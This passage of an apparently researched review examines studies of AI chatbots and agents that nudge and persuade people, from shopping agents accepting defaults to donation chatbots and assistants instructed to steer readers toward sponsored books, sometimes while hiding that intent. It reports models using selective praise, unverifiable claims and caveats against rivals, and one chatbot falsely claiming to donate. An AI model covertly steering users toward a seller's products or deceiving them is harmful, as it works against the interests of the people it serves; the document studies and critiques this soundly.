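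The study can't show whether either technique worked, because no group saw a chatbot that used neither. It was also a poor test of defaults. In a real checkout, a customer who does nothing gets the preselected shipping, but the students only looked at a picture and rated how likely they were to choose an option, so doing nothing had no advantage. Showing the social proof message, the 76% figure, in a screenshot didn't weaken it in this way. Sustainable shipping also cost extra, and Jachimowicz and colleagues found defaults to be less effective for environmental choices like this one. A shop shouldn't conclude that social proof works better than a default at a real checkout.

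### Agents that accept defaults for their users

When users send an AI agent to buy something, the seller's default affects the agent first. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* reports an experiment in which 3,600 agents based on six models shopped in a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta, for a total of 21,600 choices. Some agents found one product in each pair already selected, and others read that it had the highest customer satisfaction.

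The researchers varied which product they promoted, so that without a nudge an agent should pick the promoted one half the time. With the models' reasoning switched off, agents kept the preselected product about 92% of the time and chose the product with the best customer satisfaction rating 96% of the time. Setting reasoning to high lowered the first figure to 86% and raised the second to 98%.

Acceptance averaged 86% but varied widely between models. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, the rate expected by chance, while Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it every time. The smaller models were generally more susceptible than the larger ones. All six models already have successors, so these rates may not hold for the agents people use now.

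The results also don't show that the agents ignored what their users wanted. The instructions asked them to choose their "preferred product" for a meal with friends and gave no budget, brand or dietary needs. When nothing distinguishes two cartons of milk, keeping the preselected one is a good choice. An agent would fail its user if it bought the preselected Unlimited phone plan after being asked for the cheapest one with at least 8 gigabytes of data, but the experiment didn't include a task like this.

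Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight older models play a game and compared them with people who had played it in an earlier study. Players choose between baskets that contain different numbers of prizes, and spend points to uncover what is in them. In half the rounds, the game offered the basket with the most prizes in total as the default. Cherep and colleagues concluded that the models were much more susceptible to nudges than people were.

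In this game, though, accepting the default was a good strategy. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku all averaged 179.54 points in rounds with a default, which suggests that they accepted it every time. People averaged 174.92, and perfect play would have earned 183.64. GPT-4o mini benefited most, since without a default it averaged only 142.95, less than the 150 it would have got by choosing at random. Always accepting the default works well when whoever sets it wants the user to do well, but a phone company may want the user to buy Unlimited.

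The wording around a default also matters. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models play two games about shared resources. In the extraction game, each player takes 0 to 30 tokens from a common pool. In the contribution game, each player decides how many tokens to give, and the group of four needs 60 in total. The researchers filled in a number in advance and introduced it with one of four sentences, each of which left the model free to change it. They measured how much more likely the model was to choose that number than when it saw no default.

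| Gist of the sentence | Increase, extraction game | Increase, contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| The value is pre-selected, but you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The value has been pre-filled; keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The value is shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests the value; choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

An increase of 0.53 means that the default raised the probability of choosing that number by 53 percentage points. The sentence that most emphasized free choice had the weakest effect in both games. For some models, the wording made a drastic difference. With a default of 18 in the extraction game, for example, Llama 3.3 chose 18 almost every time with three of the sentences and almost never with the permissive one. Calling the number a suggestion from the system strengthened the effect in the extraction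 game but not in the contribution game, which only partly supports the idea that models treat defaults as endorsements.

A user's choice of agent could matter at least as much as how the phone company words its page. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model, but their averages don't support this. In the contribution game, the average increase ranged from 0.15 to 0.43 depending on the sentence used. With the first sentence alone, when the default differed from what the model would otherwise have chosen, the increase ranged from zero for Gemma 4 to 0.96 for Llama 3.3. The models also had their reasoning switched off, and in the grocery experiment reasoning made some of them much less likely to accept a default.

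## Sequential requests and social influence in charity and service chatbots

Framing, anchors and defaults can influence a single choice. Fundraisers and salespeople also use techniques that involve two requests in a row, or that mention what other people do, limited supply or a favour. These techniques suit chatbots well because a chatbot can make one request, wait for the answer and then make another. Researchers have tested them mostly with chatbots that ask for donations.

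### Starting with a small request or a large one

In the foot-in-the-door technique, someone makes a small request first and a larger one later. Freedman and Fraser (1966) phoned housewives in California and asked a few questions about the household products they used. Three days later they called again and asked to send several men to the house for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request.

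The usual explanation is that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior. A woman who has answered the questions concludes that she is the sort of person who helps with surveys, and then wants to act consistently. The effect is smaller and less reliable than the original result suggests. Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled 15 years of studies and found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) found that the technique backfired when the same person made the larger request immediately after the small one. This is a problem for chatbots, which usually make both requests within a few minutes.

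The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. The requester first asks for something so large that people will refuse, then makes the smaller request they intended all along. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After refusing, 50% agreed to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, compared with 17% of students who were asked only about the zoo trip.

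Cialdini and colleagues explained the door-in-the-face effect as an exchange of concessions, in which people feel they should give way a little because the requester has. Contrast probably explains little of the effect. Two hours at the zoo may sound short after two years of counselling, much as an anchor makes a later number seem small, but 25% agreed when the requester only described the counselling before asking about the zoo. Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in Germany and got very similar results, so door-in-the-face has the better direct replication of the two techniques.

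The phone company's assistant could use either technique. It could offer a free day of Unlimited and then suggest a one-year contract, or suggest a two-year contract with a new phone and then fall back to Unlimited by the month. In both cases, the user also learns something about the service or the offers. For example, a free day shows how fast the connection is, so the company couldn't credit every extra sale to the foot-in-the-door effect.

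### Social proof, scarcity and reciprocity

In an early demonstration of social proof, Milgram, Bickman and Berkowitz (1969) had people stand on a busy New York pavement and look up at a window. When one person did this, 4% of passers-by stopped to look, compared with 40% when 15 people did. People may copy others to fit in, or because a crowd is evidence that there is something to see. Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) found that 44% of hotel guests reused their towels when a card said most guests did, compared with 35% when the card appealed to the environment. Bohner and Schlüter (2014) couldn't reproduce this advantage in German hotels, but when Scheibehenne and colleagues (2016) combined the hotel experiments, the overall results still supported it. The shop chatbot that told students what 76% of customers had chosen also relied on social proof.

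People want something more when there is little of it or little time to get it. Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975) gave students a cookie from a jar of ten or a jar of two, and the students rated the cookie from the jar of two as more desirable. People may take short supply as a sign that a product is good or popular, and they may also resent losing the chance to choose it. Barton and colleagues (2022) pooled 131 studies of scarcity in marketing and found that the best kind of scarcity message depended on the product. Most such studies measure whether people intend to buy. In a review of 6,700 experiments on shopping websites, Browne and Swarbrick Jones (2017) estimated that low-stock warnings raised revenue per visitor by 2.9% and that social proof raised it by 2.3%. These gains are useful to a shop but small compared with the effects in the original experiments.

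Reciprocity is the habit of returning favours. In an experiment by Regan (1971), a man working for the researcher left the room and sometimes came back with a Coke for the participant. When he later asked participants to buy raffle tickets, those who had received a drink bought about twice as many as those who had not. Falk (2007) found a similar effect in a Swiss fundraising campaign, where enclosing a set of postcards increased the number of donations by 75%. But Newman and Shen (2012) found that promising a thank-you gift for donating made people give less, perhaps because it made the donation seem like a purchase.

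It is unclear how well reciprocity carries over to chatbots. The man in Regan's experiment spent his own money and a little effort, while an assistant gives up nothing when it offers a user a helpful tip. Users may feel indebted to the company, or not indebted at all.

### A chatbot that asks for feedback

The same doubt applies to foot-in-the-door, because people may not mind appearing inconsistent to a machine. An online experiment with 153 participants, published in 2021, tested the technique in customer service. After helping a user, a chatbot asked for feedback on its service. Before asking, it got some users to agree to something smaller, a version of foot-in-the-door known as the continued-question procedure. The experiment also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a human-like way, such as by making small talk.

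Human-like wording and the foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a small request, each made users more likely to give feedback. The wording seems to have worked partly by creating social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person. Foot-in-the-door can therefore work in a chat, at least when the request takes a few minutes and costs no money. The experiment had no human service agents, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot did as well as a person would have. Each of the four combinations had fewer than 40 people, so the size of the effects is also uncertain.

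Companies can use this result to learn more about their users. Adam and Benlian's *From web forms to chatbots* describes how websites are replacing forms with chatbots so that users will disclose more, such as their preferences and contact details. A form shows all its questions at once, while a chatbot can start with "How much data do you use?" and ask for a phone number only after the user has answered five questions.

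### Ten strategies for raising money

To build chatbots that choose between such techniques, researchers needed examples of people using them. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired up online workers and randomly assigned one in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The persuaders received tips, and each pair talked for at least ten turns. The researchers collected 1,017 conversations, and 54% of the people being persuaded donated.

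Four research assistants then labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations. They used ten strategies, of which seven were appeals:

- logical arguments
- emotional appeals
- evidence that the charity is credible
- foot-in-the-door
- self-modelling, in which persuaders say they will donate too
- personal stories
- information about how to donate

The other three strategies were questions about whether the person knew the charity, what they thought of donating, and their own experiences. An eleventh category covered sentences that used no strategy, such as greetings.

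Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to assign these labels using the sentence, the other person's previous message and the point in the conversation. It was right 74.8% of the time. Their 18.1% baseline is the share of the most common strategy, credibility appeals, but always guessing "no strategy" would have been right 40% of the time. The network was less accurate on the rarer labels and tended to mistake foot-in-the-door for logical argument.

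That mistake is understandable, because many sentences labelled foot-in-the-door don't involve two requests. One example is "sometimes even a small help is a lot". In a sample conversation, the label is also applied when a persuader who has already proposed giving the full 30 cents remarks that a little money means a lot in poor countries. Such remarks make a small donation seem respectable, which may well be persuasive, but Freedman and Fraser tested something different. Later systems that used the dataset also used its label.

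### Why the link with donations isn't an effect

Wang and colleagues tested which persuasion strategies were associated with donations among 252 people. Only providing information about how to donate had a statistically significant association (coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.06 for foot-in-the-door). They suggest either that clear instructions make donating easier or that people who already want to donate ask how to do it.

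The sample conversation supports the second explanation. After the persuader mentions donating, the other person replies "That sounds great" and asks whether the money comes out of their pay. The persuader says yes, in a sentence labeled as donation information. The other person had therefore shown willingness before the persuader used the strategy. Assigning the roles at random doesn't solve this problem, because persuaders could still adapt to what they heard. To test the strategy's effect properly, researchers would have to choose at random which persuaders explain the procedure, whether or not anyone asks.

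Chance is another possible explanation. If none of the ten strategies were linked to donations and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The researchers also ran many more tests to look for strategies that suit particular personalities. Among the 20 combinations of a strategy with a decision-making style, the only significant result was that foot-in-the-door was associated with more donations among intuitive decision makers. Chance alone would produce an average of one significant result in 20 tests, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results.

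A more useful finding from the same paper is that 88 of the 236 people who agreed to donate during the labelled conversations gave nothing when they then entered the amount in private. The paper gives this as 43%, but 88 out of 236 is 37%. Either way, people who tell a chatbot they will donate may give nothing, and many later studies measure only whether people agreed.

### Strategies written by a language model

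Some of the researchers later built a donation chatbot and varied whether it introduced itself as a person or a machine. Early systems like this followed a fixed agenda. With LLMs, researchers no longer had to write the strategies themselves, but the models made things up. One invented a story about a poor girl called Maria whom Save the Children had rescued.

*Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes PersuaBot, a system designed to persuade without making false claims. PersuaBot first has an LLM write a reply. It then splits the reply into parts, names the strategy behind each part and checks the facts against the charity's website. If a claim has no support, PersuaBot searches for a true one that serves the same purpose. If it finds none, it drops the strategy. In one reply, it replaced Maria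 with Maha and Maya, two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen whom the charity had helped. In the donation task, the researchers counted 72 strategies, compared with the ten in Persuasion for Good.

In a test of PersuaBot, 160 online workers role-played a conversation with one of four chatbots and rated how persuasive it was from 1 to 5. PersuaBot scored 3.9, GPT-3.5 without fact-checking scored 3.5, and a chatbot with hand-written strategies for this charity scored 3.3. If the spreads reported with these averages are standard deviations, PersuaBot's lead over the hand-written chatbot is clear, but its lead over GPT-3.5 could be chance (p of about 0.07). Its gain in accuracy is clearer, as evidence supported 94.3% of PersuaBot's claims, compared with 76.1% of GPT-3.5's.

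Nobody in this experiment had to donate any money, so it shows which chatbot people found persuasive, not which one raised more. It also can't separate the effect of the persuasion strategies from the effect of the information the chatbot gave. For example, PersuaBot told one doubtful worker that 85% of the charity's spending went to its programmes, which is a good reason to trust the charity with a donation.

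The workers rated the hand-written chatbot as less honest than the others. One complained that it had claimed to donate regularly, which made it seem human. Its strategies came from the Persuasion for Good conversations, where a persuader who said "I will match your donation" could do so, but a chatbot that says this is lying. Copying human techniques can therefore turn ordinary persuasion into deception, even if the designers did not intend it.

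### Thirty-one strategies and unwilling donors

Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) thought ten strategies left out too much. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, they used LLMs to help compile a list of 31 from social psychology, behavioural economics and communication research, including door-in-the-face, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof, time pressure and framing. At each turn, their GPT-4o-based agent picks a strategy based on the conversation so far and writes one sentence.

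They tested it on 300 simulated people, also played by GPT-4o, with ages, incomes and personalities taken from real participants in Persuasion for Good. Each simulated person started with one of five attitudes, ranging from very keen to refusing. After each turn, GPT-4o mini judged whether the person intended to donate. The agent succeeded with 83% of the simulated people when given the 31 strategies and a short description of each, 76% when given the ten older strategies, and 55% when given no list.

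People who were already keen nearly always agreed, so the differences between versions came from the unwilling people. The table shows how many of them each version persuaded in Japanese and in English.

| Starting attitude | Language | No list | Ten strategies | 31 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | Japanese | 13 of 53 | 34 of 53 | 43 of 53 |
| Reluctant | English | 3 of 53 | 13 of 53 | 21 of 53 |
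| Refuses outright | Japanese | 5 of 62 | 21 of 62 | 31 of 62 |
| Refuses outright | English | 0 of 62 | 6 of 62 | 14 of 62 |

Nozue and colleagues see the agent's success with unwilling people as both an achievement and a concern, since the same agent could sell people things they don't want. But the added techniques probably don't explain much of that success. In the Japanese conversations, only about a tenth of the agent's messages used a strategy that had no equivalent on the older list of ten. Scarcity accounted for 1.3% of messages and social proof for 0.4%, and the agent almost never used reciprocity or door-in-the-face. Its use of two strategies already on the older list changed more. Logical arguments rose from 4% to 13% of messages, and questions about whether the person knew the charity rose from under 1% to 17%.

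The agent labelled about a quarter of its messages foot-in-the-door, a typical one being "Why not start with $1?", but the experiment couldn't test that technique either. The conversation ended and counted as a success as soon as the simulated person agreed to give anything, so the agent never made the larger request. The researchers also didn't record the amounts, and a $1 donation counted the same as a $100 one.

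Human judges compared some of the new agent's conversations with those of the ten-strategy version and preferred the new agent's in 72.5% of cases. These judges came from the researchers' own institutions, agreed with each other only moderately, and were reading other people's conversations. They found the new agent too quick to push its suggestions without considering the other person's point of view.

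### Optimistic and pessimistic chatbots

A donation experiment with human participants got a much weaker result. In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 344 people talked for three minutes to a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot was either optimistic or pessimistic. Before the chat, some people saw a picture of a polar bear and her cubs in pleasant surroundings, some saw the bears in distress, and some saw no picture. Each person then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

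People trusted the optimistic chatbot more and thought it more competent and well-meaning. Donations averaged €5.42 with the optimistic chatbot and €4.82 with the pessimistic one, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.08, d of about 0.17). Genç and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's attitude didn't affect donations. The data don't quite support this, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −€0.17 to €1.37. They had planned the study to detect a medium-sized effect, and would have needed more than 500 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.17.

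People who saw no picture gave the most, and significantly more than those who saw the distressed bears. The researchers had predicted that the happy picture would increase donations, and earlier research had found that sad pictures often do. When people then divided another €10 between this charity and their favourite one, neither the pictures nor the chatbot's attitude made a detectable difference. Because the pictures' effect was unexpected and appeared on only one of two similar measures, it needs to be replicated before charities act on it.

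Genç and colleagues also report that people who felt more empathy gave more, and that empathy explained part of the pictures' effect. But they asked about empathy after the donation. Someone who has just given away €9 may report more sympathy for polar bears to make sense of their own generosity, through the same self-perception that is supposed to make foot-in-the-door work. This makes it hard to tell whether empathy led people to give or giving led them to report more empathy.

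### How well simulated users match people

Simulated users are inexpensive, do not get bored, and let researchers test manipulative techniques without exposing anyone to them. The results are useful only if the simulated users respond to persuasion roughly as people do. Furumai and colleagues tested the same four chatbots on simulated users and on people, which allows a rough comparison. An LLM played the simulated users, who were either open to persuasion ("soft") or sceptical and unfriendly ("tough"), and workers rated the transcripts of these conversations.

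| Chatbot | Soft simulated users | Tough simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Hand-written strategies | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Fact-focused chatbot | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

GPT-3.5 alone matched or beat PersuaBot in the simulations, but real users preferred PersuaBot. Some of this difference may be noise, and rating a transcript is different from rating one's own conversation. The researchers also noticed that simulated users talked freely about their thoughts and feelings, which gave the chatbots something to respond to. Some real users just wrote "No, I will not donate," and the chatbots started to repeat themselves.

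The simulated people in Nozue and colleagues' experiment also look too easy to persuade. The researchers first told them to resist, but dropped this instruction because it made their replies repetitive. With the 31-strategy agent, none of the 300 ended up less willing to donate than they started, in either language. In the defence-spending experiment by Wise and colleagues, by contrast, some people moved away from the chatbot's position. Switching from Japanese to English also cut the agent's success with outright refusers from 50% to 23%, even though the personas and charity were the same. The 50% figure therefore depends as much on how GPT-4o plays a reluctant donor in Japanese as on how persuasive the agent is.

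Pilli and Nallur directly compared LLMs' predictions with the choices of all 1,648 people in their framing and status quo experiments. Results varied between problems. GPT-4 models predicted choices more accurately than GPT-5 and open-weight models, and reproduced people's biases more closely. More capable models may be more likely to give the best answer than to predict people's mistakes, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

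Pilli and Nallur point out that accuracy can be misleading because a model can score well by always predicting the biased option. In their road-safety problem, for example, 51% of people chose the 60/40 split after the simple dialogue when it was the current option, and 14% chose it when the even split was current. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right about two-thirds of the time. But it would also imply that everyone in the first group chose 60/40 and nobody in the second did, which gives an effect size (h) of 3.14, the largest possible, when the real effect was 0.83. A company that tested its sales techniques on such a model would greatly overestimate their effect.

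Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, found this kind of all-or-nothing behaviour more widely. They had ten LLMs take part in reconstructions of 12 classic psychology and economics experiments, with four ways of setting up the simulated participants, and analysed the answers with the original statistical tests. One of their measures asks whether people and models lead to the same conclusion about an effect:

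agreement = π_h·π_m + (1 − π_h)·(1 − π_m)

Here π_h is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and π_m is the same probability given the model's data. Both start from even odds. If the human data make an effect practically certain (π_h = 1) and the model's data make it unlikely (π_m = 0.13), agreement is 0.13. Another measure compares effect sizes, so a model that shows the same effect as humans but ten times as strong scores lower.

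Agreement was limited and inconsistent. The set-up of the simulated participants made a large difference, but results didn't steadily improve with more detail, larger models or combinations of models. The experiments were also well known and probably appeared in the models' training data, so the models may do even worse with new ones.

If the set-up matters this much, researchers can get almost any result by trying enough variations. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) demonstrated this with 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment. The versions combined nine models, five estimation questions, three kinds of instruction, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor and two rules for handling outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates move away from the anchor, to above 1. In people it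 is typically between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all seem to anchor like humans, and present the result as robust.

Not all of this spread comes from arbitrary choices, because even a model that anchored exactly like a person would produce different results across the 2,430 versions. One of the three presentations used incidental numbers, which hardly affect people either, and people respond more to extreme anchors. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and doesn't claim to settle whether LLMs anchor.

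Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the exact model, prompts and exclusion rules in advance, and disclose how many versions they tried beforehand. This matters more with simulated participants than with real ones, because another run takes only seconds and costs pennies. Readers could then see, for example, how many versions of a simulated reluctant donor a team had tried before one agreed to donate.

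## How chatbots steer shoppers towards chosen products

The best evidence comes from experiments in which people choose a product, because simulated customers can't show how many shoppers a chatbot would steer. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report the most detailed of these experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average.

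### A bookshop with randomly chosen sponsors

One in five books people saw was sponsored, and the researchers' software picked these at random. In a real shop, a sponsored product may sell well because it is good or suits the people who see it. Here the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, so people who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

Some participants used a search page that listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top. Others asked an LLM assistant, which answered each search with a swipeable row of five books, with the sponsored one first. In the neutral version of the chat, the assistant used the books' original descriptions. The persuasive version had the same layout, but the assistant had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

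Two further versions varied how open the chatbot was about persuading. In one, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. In the other, the model had instructions to hide its intent to persuade. The software randomly assigned each chat user to one of five models: Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

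| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of $1 | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 33.1% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 30.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat with label and warning | 55.5% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat with hidden intent | 40.7% | 38.2% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

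Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral chat (Cohen's h of about 0.71). Switching from search to neutral chat added only 4.4 points, which could be due to chance.

The label and warning lowered the share by 5.7 points, but this too could be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless either. The labelled and hidden-intent groups also took part in February 2026, about two weeks after the other three, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that they were comparable to those groups. This matters little for the 20-point drop when the model hid its intent, but more for a difference as small as 5.7 points.

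Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models. But only about 80 people talked to each model in each version, so even a gap of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Whether people valued the books they chose

After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers settled on $1 because almost everyone in a pilot took the money when they offered $2. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences. (The researchers later found that they couldn't send the books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this when choosing.)

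Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction, since people would otherwise have given up the sponsored books more readily. The test supports a weaker conclusion, because most people didn't want their book much. About two-thirds of every group, whether or not a chatbot had steered them, preferred a dollar. The test also doesn't show whether a book was worth $1.50 or $6 to someone. If a chatbot led a reader to choose a book worth $1.50 to them instead of one worth $6 that they would have found without it, they would turn down the dollar for either book but still be worse off. Researchers could measure that loss by asking people for the smallest amount they would accept in place of the book.

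The result benefits sellers either way. If people kept sponsored books as often as other books, about 23 in 100 users of the persuasive chatbot kept a sponsored book, compared with 7 in 100 users of the search page.

The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share of people keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, which could be chance, by 3.2 in the neutral chat group and by about 5 in each of the three persuasion groups. In the persuasive chat, the number of people keeping their book fell by about a seventh.

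Salvi and colleagues interpret this drop as reactance, meaning that people resist when they feel manipulated. People could also have sensibly changed their minds, because a recommendation is weaker evidence that a book will suit you once you know that someone arranged it. The equally large drop among people who had already seen the labels is harder to explain. They may not have connected the labels with what the chatbot told them, or may have disliked hearing the experiment described as a study of manipulation.

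### How many people noticed

"Detection accuracy" in the table is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, so the measure combines how many people noticed bias with how accurately they identified sponsored books. In the persuasive chat, only 22% of people reported any bias, but about 80% of the books those people named were sponsored.

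About 11% of people reported bias even after the neutral chat. Open persuasion raised that figure by around 12 points, and hidden persuasion by only 4. But hiding the intent also reduced the share of sponsored choices by about a third, from 61.2% to 40.7%. A company that worries about its reputation might accept fewer sponsored choices if fewer people report bias.

The strangest result is that 60% of people in the labelled group reported no bias, although they had read a warning and the sponsored books were labelled. So many people are unlikely to have missed both. Perhaps they didn't consider an openly labelled advertisement biased, which is close to Salvi and colleagues' own explanation. If so, some people in the other groups may also have realised that the chatbot was selling something but reported no bias.

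### How the models described the books

Two of the researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven strategies the models used, six that promote a book and five that criticise it. Three other LLMs then labelled every book description, and a strategy counted only if all three agreed. The table shows the main differences between sponsored and other books in the persuasive chat, with examples of what the phone company's assistant might say to sell Unlimited instead of Basic.

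| Strategy | More common for | Difference in percentage points | Phone-plan equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong praise | Sponsored books | 96 | "Unlimited is a fantastic plan." |
| Link to the user's tastes | Sponsored books | 65 | "You stream on the train, so Unlimited is made for you." |
| Claims the model couldn't check | Sponsored books | 43 | "Critics rave about Unlimited." |
| Social proof | Sponsored books | 33 | "Our customers love Unlimited." |
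| Caveats and warnings | Other books | 55 | "Basic is cheap, but it might feel restrictive." |
| Flat description | Other books | 42 | "Basic is a 10-gigabyte plan." |

The models also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. Provably false praise, such as an invented award, was rare, with a difference of only 3 points. When told to hide their intent, the models still added caveats to other books more often, by 38 points, but the gap in flat descriptions shrank to 8 points.

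Much of this is emphasis framing, since the models stressed the strengths of one book and the weaknesses of the rest. A seller can also do this without criticising a product, as in the flat descriptions. "Basic is a 10-gigabyte plan" is true and fair, but after three enthusiastic sentences about Unlimited, it gives the user no reason to want Basic. Claims about critics that the model had no way to check go beyond emphasis, because they may be false.

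### Why the strategy analysis doesn't establish causes

Salvi and colleagues also tested which strategies predicted success in the 1,207 persuasive conversations. Their mediation model, which tries to trace how an instruction affects choices through the strategies it produces, has this form:

Y = α + β_1·Δ_1 + … + β_11·Δ_11 + (effects of the version and the LLM) + ε

Y is 1 if the person chose a sponsored book and 0 if not. Each Δ measures how unevenly the model used one strategy in that conversation, with positive values favouring the sponsored books. If the model added caveats to three of four ordinary books and to none of the sponsored ones, Δ for caveats would be 0.75. The coefficient for caveats was 20.9 percentage points, so this person would be about 16 points more likely to choose a sponsored book than someone whose chatbot added caveats to both kinds of book at the same rate.

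The models' success in persuading people was associated with flat descriptions of non-sponsored books (coefficient 18.9) and links to the user's tastes (11.8). Strong praise had no significant association with success. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded people more by playing down the non-sponsored books than by talking up the sponsored ones.

The data can't support that ranking, because the models praised almost every sponsored book, leaving too few unpraised ones to show whether praise helped. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still call the dominance of disparagement notable.

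The other coefficients don't measure causal effects either, because the models chose their strategies in response to what people wrote. If a reader says early on that the sponsored thriller sounds perfect, the model has little reason to say much about the other four books. The reader's preference then causes the flat descriptions rather than resulting from them. Readers with vague tastes may also give a model more room to criticise rival books and be easier to persuade whether or not it does so. The same problem affected the link between donation information and giving in Wang and colleagues' charity conversations.

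This also limits the study's mediation model. Hiding the intent cut sponsored choices by 20.5 points, and the model attributes 11.8 of those points to changes in strategy. It multiplies the change in each strategy by that strategy's association with sponsored choices. For example, the gap in flat descriptions shrank by 34 points, and 0.34 times the associated 18.9 points gives about 6.4 points. Random assignment would make the estimated change in strategy causal, apart from the two weeks between the groups, but the link from strategy to choice is still only an association. Salvi and colleagues say they can't rule out other explanations for it.

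A direct test would randomise the strategies. Some models would praise the sponsored book and describe its rivals fairly, while others would describe the sponsored book plainly and add caveats about its rivals.

### Steering between two novels

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 528 people in the United Kingdom talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant for ten minutes. Participants then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy, *Norwegian Wood* or *Kafka on the Shore*. The assistant had instructions to steer each person towards one of the novels, chosen at random, without lying.

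The share of people choosing a given novel differed by 36 percentage points depending on which novel the chatbot steered them towards. Werner and colleagues describe this as 36% of people who would switch. Because they had no neutral chatbot, the figure is the sum of two effects, one from steering people towards each book. Whatever people would have chosen after a neutral chat, the two effects must average 18 points, about half the effect that Salvi and colleagues found. The choice was also hypothetical.

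Despite the title, 61% of people said the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of these correctly named the book it favoured. Steering worked on them too. They probably noticed more often than the e-book readers because the instructions told them that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books, correct answers could earn them £2, and favouritism is easier to spot with only two products. The study also had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how many people would have said this anyway.

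One of the conversations shows how a chatbot can steer a user against their interests without making a false statement. The user said they liked fantasy and crime. The assistant was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic novel, but admitted that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats, was closer to fantasy. A friend with no interest in the sale would probably have recommended *Kafka on the Shore*. The assistant instead suggested that trying something new was exciting, and later warned that the loose ends in *Kafka on the Shore* might be frustrating.

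### Spending more with ordinary chatbots

A chatbot can also change what people buy without being instructed to. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search, another used ChatGPT, and a third used Gemini. A fourth used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

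All three chatbot groups spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the steering version, at more than €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. The products had similar Amazon ratings in every group, so Zac and Gal conclude that people paid more without getting better quality. But ratings are a rough measure of quality, and some buyers may like a familiar brand. The size of the increase is also uncertain because each group had only about 66 people.

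Zac and Gal offer two explanations. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots tended to suggest well-known brands, which often cost more. The steering version also used slightly warmer language. In one conversation about a black T-shirt, it asked whether the shopper wouldn't prefer something "a little more premium". The experiment didn't vary brands and wording separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. People who used chatbots found the task harder than those who used search, and trusted the tool less. Some may have spent more because they stopped looking for a cheaper shirt.

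### What carries over from choice architecture

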